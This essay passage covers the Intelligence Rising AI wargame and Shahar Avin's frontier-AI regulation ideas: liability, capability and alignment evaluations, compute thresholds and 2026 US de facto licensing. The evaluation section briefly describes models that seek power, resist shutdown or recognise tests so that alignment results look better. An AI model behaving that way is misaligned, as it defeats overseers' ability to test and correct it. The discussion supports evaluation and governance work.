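In the 43 games, no team chose to delay deploying RTAI over imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game and many players already knew and cared about AI risk. Some groups did pause development before anyone reached RTAI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that these games often ended better.

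The finding may not apply to ordinary product launches. A company that held back one model could keep developing the next, but a team with RTAI may believe that waiting would let a rival decide the future. Players also risk nothing outside the room, while a company that releases a dangerous model can lose customers and face lawsuits. No one knows what a company would do at the last step of a real race.

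### How far the rules produced the results

Some findings follow partly from the game's design. The facilitators built it so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, and they observed companies racing ahead and governments reacting late. They also made nationalisation harder in the United States than in China, and found that China did it more easily. These results show how players act under the designers' assumptions, but they are weak evidence that the assumptions are right.

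The rules explain less of the players' other behaviour. The players of the Chinese government and the Chinese company spent most of their turns at the same table, though nobody told them to plan their moves together. Companies broke their promises in secret without being required to, and teams always had the option to delay. The format may still have influenced these choices. Everyone knows the session will end within hours, so a team that breaks a treaty in the last turn won't have to deal with its former partners afterwards, whereas real governments have to expect retaliation and further negotiations.

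The players were an unusual group. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. The preprint by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) lists every game. Most groups were in the United States or Europe, including Britain. One was in Singapore, and none with a stated location was in China. Four games were for AI companies. No client is listed as a government, although three are listed only as "other".

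This makes the findings about China particularly uncertain. Players usually portrayed its government as steady, attentive to safety and less erratic than the American government after an election. But the facilitators noticed that their mostly Western players were more comfortable in Western roles, and that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

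Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They designed the game, ran it, interpreted it and wrote the paper, and they shared lessons along the way, so their three accounts are not independent. The separate lists and Saeri's role reduce the risk that one facilitator's view dominated, but they cannot remove a bias all three share. The authors argue that the players' expertise made their actions more realistic. They answer the objection that four teams cannot represent the world by saying that, in early games with more kinds of actor, those without advanced AI or the power to regulate it rarely changed the outcome. They want groups in other parts of the world to build and run their own games, which would be a much better test.

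The game assumes rapid AI progress, which Avin and colleagues conceded in 2020 was "in no way certain". They chose this assumption partly to make the game more engaging, partly because players could not realistically act out the politics of 2050, and partly because decision-makers would need the practice if change did come quickly. They told players about this bias after every game. By 2024 the facilitators thought the sped-up timeline had been closer to events than their own earlier estimates. They had built the game around large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and had not foreseen how much start-ups would matter.

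### Effects on players and use since 2025

The facilitators describe Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching tool, so its effect on players matters at least as much as its value for research. They believe it can change people's views considerably. Players tended to worry about privacy, false information and biased algorithms early in a game, and about catastrophe later. Since the game leads towards radically transformative AI (RTAI), that shift is not evidence that players left with different beliefs.

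A separate study by Lara Mani, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher should provide better evidence, because it uses surveys and interviews with the players. The preprint listed it as forthcoming in 2024, and the *Futures* article still described it as forthcoming in February 2025. CSER describes surveys before and after the game and observation during play, but gives no results.

The team has kept adapting the game. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* reported in March 2025 that teams could represent companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which partly fixes the neglect of start-ups. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he wanted to bring the game to Washington, especially to members of the Trump administration, to persuade them that some coordination on AI was a matter of national security. A charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, now manages the game, and the number of facilitators has grown since 2023.

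Also in 2023, the designers made their biggest change to the rules by adding a "policy tree" based on research into how governments could regulate frontier AI. The study left out games that used it. Those games might go differently, because players in government teams had often struggled to think of effective rules by themselves.

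## Avin's views on regulating the most powerful AI systems

Government players in Intelligence Rising struggled to think of rules, but Avin has ideas of his own. He set out many of them in an interview, apparently in 2022, with Michaël Trazzi on *The Inside View*, a podcast about existential risk from AI. He favours binding rules, and argued that transport and digital technology already depend on them and that people tend to notice regulation only when it fails. Three large joint papers from 2023 and 2024 develop some of the same ideas, though he led none of them. His own scheme, published in the summer of 2023, goes further than those papers.

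### Writing rules before rapid change

Avin described the problem of timing as the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Early on, a government can still change a technology's course but knows too little about its effects to write good rules. Later the effects are clear, but so many people depend on the technology that it is hard to change. Avin wanted regulators to act between these two stages, starting with rules they could extend or revise.

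At the time, governments were interested in AI mainly because of bias and privacy. Avin wanted them to use that interest to build institutions that could later deal with drone swarms or manipulative chatbots, and to make rules quicker to update. He compared very rapid AI progress to an explosion, which has to be regulated before it happens. He thought that once AI is transforming the world from month to month, regulators will be too late unless they have powerful AI of their own. Governments in his game also usually reacted late, partly because of how the game was designed.

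*From Principles to Rules*, a paper on regulating frontier AI, distinguishes broad principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, from specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. A principle can still apply after large changes in technology, but companies may not know how to comply and regulators may struggle to prove a breach. A specific rule is easier to enforce but goes out of date sooner. To make the rules easy to update, a legislature could pass the principle and let a regulator revise the protocols, but this gives more power to unelected officials.

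Regulators also need to know what is coming, and Avin was not confident that the most advanced research was public. Publishing brings a company prestige and talented applicants, while secrecy lets it build on a result before its rivals can. DeepMind's language model Gopher is one case that supports him. DeepMind announced it in December 2021, but *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that the model's documentation suggests it was developed in December 2020. If so, a regulator relying on public announcements would have learned of Gopher about a year after it was developed.

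### Fines and proof of safety

Avin wanted developers to pay fines when their systems cause harm. Economists call this internalising an externality, because the company has to account for a cost that would otherwise fall on other people. He also wanted what he called "alignment red tape". Before deploying a system and profiting from it, a company would have to pay for proof that the system was secure and aligned, meaning that it behaves as intended. More powerful systems would require more proof.

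Avin drew a comparison with medical AI start-ups, which accept inspections as part of running a risky business and whose staff can face prison if they break the rules. He acknowledged that regulation has drawbacks, and thought Europe's heavy regulation helped explain why it has no very large technology companies, but he was more worried about the United States.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his "AI czar", accepts only half of this approach. He wants product liability to discipline developers, without an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability would work reasonably well for harms a company can pay for, but less well for larger ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company worth $50 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion,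 but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion.

Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but no payment can compensate for an existential catastrophe. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how likely such extreme harm is. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks described the fears about AI as "becoming a panic". If he is right, liability may be enough, and requiring proof before deployment would mostly add delay.

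### Deciding what to test

A developer can prove that a system is safe only if somebody knows what to measure. Avin had worked on this with the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and others since 2018. In their first paper, with Fernando Martínez-Plumed as lead author, they objected that researchers reported how well AI systems performed but neglected the data, computing power, expert knowledge and human supervision the systems needed. A record score means less if it took a hundred times as much computing power. In 2019 they surveyed the characteristics that affect a system's safety, including its internal design and how it and its surroundings affect each other. In a 2020 paper, they compared safety research with the techniques AI researchers use, such as reinforcement learning, and the kinds of system they build. They found that safety research concentrated on a few paradigms and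 did too little to anticipate more capable systems.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, turned from surveying such characteristics to testing for them. Avin was thirteenth of the 21 authors. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable political disruption. They proposed two kinds of test:

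- Dangerous capability evaluations ask what a model could do. The authors list nine capabilities, including hacking, deception, acquiring weapons and building new AI systems.
- Alignment evaluations ask what a model tends to do, such as whether it seeks power, resists being shut down or pursues goals nobody gave it.

Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm when misused or misaligned. The developer would then need very strong protection against misuse and very strong evidence of alignment before deploying it. Testing would start with smaller models, before the main training run, and continue at regular intervals during it. The developer should delay or pause if the results are worrying. If the results are good, it would release the model gradually and keep monitoring it.

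Shevlane and colleagues also list situational awareness, which includes the ability to recognise a test, as a dangerous capability. This ability makes the "Volkswagen problem" more serious, because a good result on an alignment test is weaker evidence when the model is more capable.

Avin had also warned in the interview that many narrow systems could interact badly even if none of them was dangerous alone, a danger that tests of single models would mostly miss. Each system is built to optimize a measurable stand-in for what its designers want, and its side effects can set off another system with a faulty target. For example, an automated lender might cut credit to a district where house prices are falling, and an automated valuation system might then lower its prices further because credit is scarce. Both systems might still pass their own tests. Shevlane and colleagues left such "structural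 risks" out of their proposal because they depend so heavily on factors outside the model.

### From joint proposals to Avin's own blueprint

Avin co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others, but was not one of the six who set its direction. The paper says that being an author does not imply agreement with all of it. Anderljung and colleagues identify three problems that make frontier models hard to regulate.

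Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Users found, for example, that some models solved problems better when told to reason step by step. Developers also cannot reliably stop a released model from causing harm, because users keep finding ways around its safeguards. Finally, models spread quickly. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in 2023, people posted it on several websites within a week. Stanford researchers then used it in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600.

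Avin and his co-authors propose three building blocks for regulating frontier models. Experts, companies and public bodies would develop safety standards, which could later become law. Regulators would learn about the models and their development through registration, reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Governments would then make developers comply. Options include letting a supervisory authority punish violations and requiring licences to deploy, and possibly to develop, frontier models. The paper warns against both overregulation and moving too slowly.

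Avin (2023) published his own scheme, *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, a week after that paper came out. He called it his "opinionated take" and invited others to comment or make their own versions. He was discussing a secondment to the UK government at the time, but wrote in a personal capacity.

Avin's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* is a flow chart for regulating civilian AI within one country. It would affect fewer than 1% of developers. Before a company trains a large new model, its compute provider would check whether the company is on a sanctions list. The next step would depend on the model's expected risk. Low-risk models would leave the scheme and remain subject to ordinary law. Training a very high-risk model would be a serious crime. For a high-risk model, the company would need either a licence or approval from a recognised peer review process, and an auditor would review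 the company's risk assessment.

The company then trains the smallest useful version and submits it to outside evaluators. If they find no unexpected risks, the company can train larger versions, with further evaluations along the way. If a model shows unexpected dangerous behaviour at any stage, the company must stop, tell the regulator, publish a warning and fund research into the problem. Before release, experts try to provoke harmful behaviour and members of the public give their views on the model's benefits and risks. If the benefits outweigh the risks, the company releases the model gradually and is liable for harm caused by its negligence.

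In the last stage, the company keeps exclusive control for some years, much as a drug company holds a patent before others can sell generic versions. An auditor then reassesses the model. If it is safe enough, it becomes open source, and otherwise a national body or international consortium takes it over. Avin described this use of an exclusivity period as new in frontier AI regulation.

The blueprint turns Avin's call for proof before deployment into a sequence of decisions that starts before training. It does less to address his concern about interacting systems, because low-risk models leave the process at the start. Avin himself listed other gaps, including military and intelligence uses, deception that appears without warning between two training steps, and conflict between countries that fear falling behind. He also marked most of the legal groundwork as not started, including a national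 regulator, licences and the capacity to detect illegal training.

### Why regulate compute

Rules about training AI systems depend on regulators knowing who is training them. Avin argued that compute is easier to regulate than data because it is physical. Anyone can copy data almost for free, but additional chips have to be manufactured. The 2020 report on verifiable claims had already proposed better ways to measure compute.

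Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, developed the argument at length. Avin was sixteenth of 19 authors, in rough order of contribution, and was not one of the eight primary authors. They name four properties that make compute suitable for regulation:

- Detectability: training a frontier model can take thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which is hard to hide.
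- Excludability: a supplier can deny someone access to chips.
- Quantifiability: people can measure, report and verify the amount of computing power.
- A concentrated supply chain: a few companies dominate important steps in designing and making the chips.

Governments could use this control over compute for visibility, such as by keeping an international register of chips. They could also use it for allocation, by giving more compute to beneficial projects or changing the overall pace of AI progress, and for enforcement, such as by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. Sastry and colleagues disagreed considerably about which of these measures, if any, would be desirable.

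The simplest version is a threshold that imposes extra requirements on any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Anderljung and colleagues tentatively suggested 10^26 operations, perhaps more than any model had used by 2023. Better algorithms weaken such a threshold over time. If they halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 1.25 × 10^25 after three years, an eighth of the threshold.

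Some dangerous systems don't need much compute. In one experiment that Anderljung and colleagues cite, researchers asked a drug-discovery system to find toxic molecules. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. A compute threshold also does little once training is over, because people can copy a finished model and run it for far less than it cost to train.

Defenders of thresholds can reply that compute is only a first filter. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, but a developer knows roughly how much compute it plans to use, so a threshold can identify who must run tests. In his notes to the blueprint, Avin repeated the warning that compute is a crude measure and that rules should ideally depend on specific capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues preferred separate laws for narrow systems, since someone who deliberately builds a tool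 for designing poisons shows clear intent.

Compute controls can also threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. Sastry and colleagues would therefore exempt small-scale computing, review the controls periodically and add legal safeguards. Regular review helps with outdated thresholds, but lowering a threshold as algorithms improve brings more and more small developers under the controls. Regulators who leave it unchanged miss models as capable as those that first worried them.

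### Licensing without a licensing law

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order with a "voluntary framework" for giving the government early access to frontier models. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security explained that a mandatory system would have needed authority from an existing law or a new one. But on 12 June the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The models returned on 1 July, and OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

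In *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article, Conner (2026) also calls the result de facto licensing. The framework was still unpublished, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

These events fit Avin's warning about waiting too long. A government that had opposed regulation intervened without a settled procedure when a model alarmed it. Under his blueprint, risk categories would have been set in advance and the models evaluated during training, so a company would have known the conditions before spending money on a release.

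The same events expose a weakness in licensing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls the American system arbitrary. Officials with that much discretion could use it against companies they dislike. Avin's blueprint lists concentration of power among developers as a threat, but not this kind of government abuse. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that danger, and Sastry and colleagues had asked for safeguards like these.

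Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more formal system in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Much of his proposal resembles Avin's 2023 blueprint, though Avin also wanted public consultation and the eventual release of safe models as open source. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposal was received coldly outside Anthropic.

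Axios reported in December 2026 that Sacks had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that large companies shape regulation to suit themselves, often by supporting requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford. Some supporters of regulation share the concern. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) argues that Trump is wrong to reject regulation, but he does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

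Avin works at a university, so the charge is less plausible as an explanation of his motives. It has more force against the joint work, because three of the six people who set the direction of *Frontier AI Regulation* worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Rules can also protect large companies even when nobody intended them to. Avin's blueprint limits this by exempting nearly all developers and ending each company's exclusive control after some years. A start-up trying to catch up with the leaders would still need a licence and outside evaluations, and would have less money to pay for them.

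Another objection is that it is too early to know which rules will help. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, takes seriously the possibility that superintelligence will arrive soon but considers most current proposals for governing it premature. He prefers measures that people are unlikely to regret whatever happens, such as technical defences and work that also makes today's products safer. Some of Avin's proposals meet that standard, including incident reporting and a larger pool of skilled auditors. Licences and criminal bans are harder to justify by it, because they could block useful models if the danger proves small. But governments need years to train inspectors and learn how to detect illegal model training, so they cannot wait until a dangerous model appears to begin.
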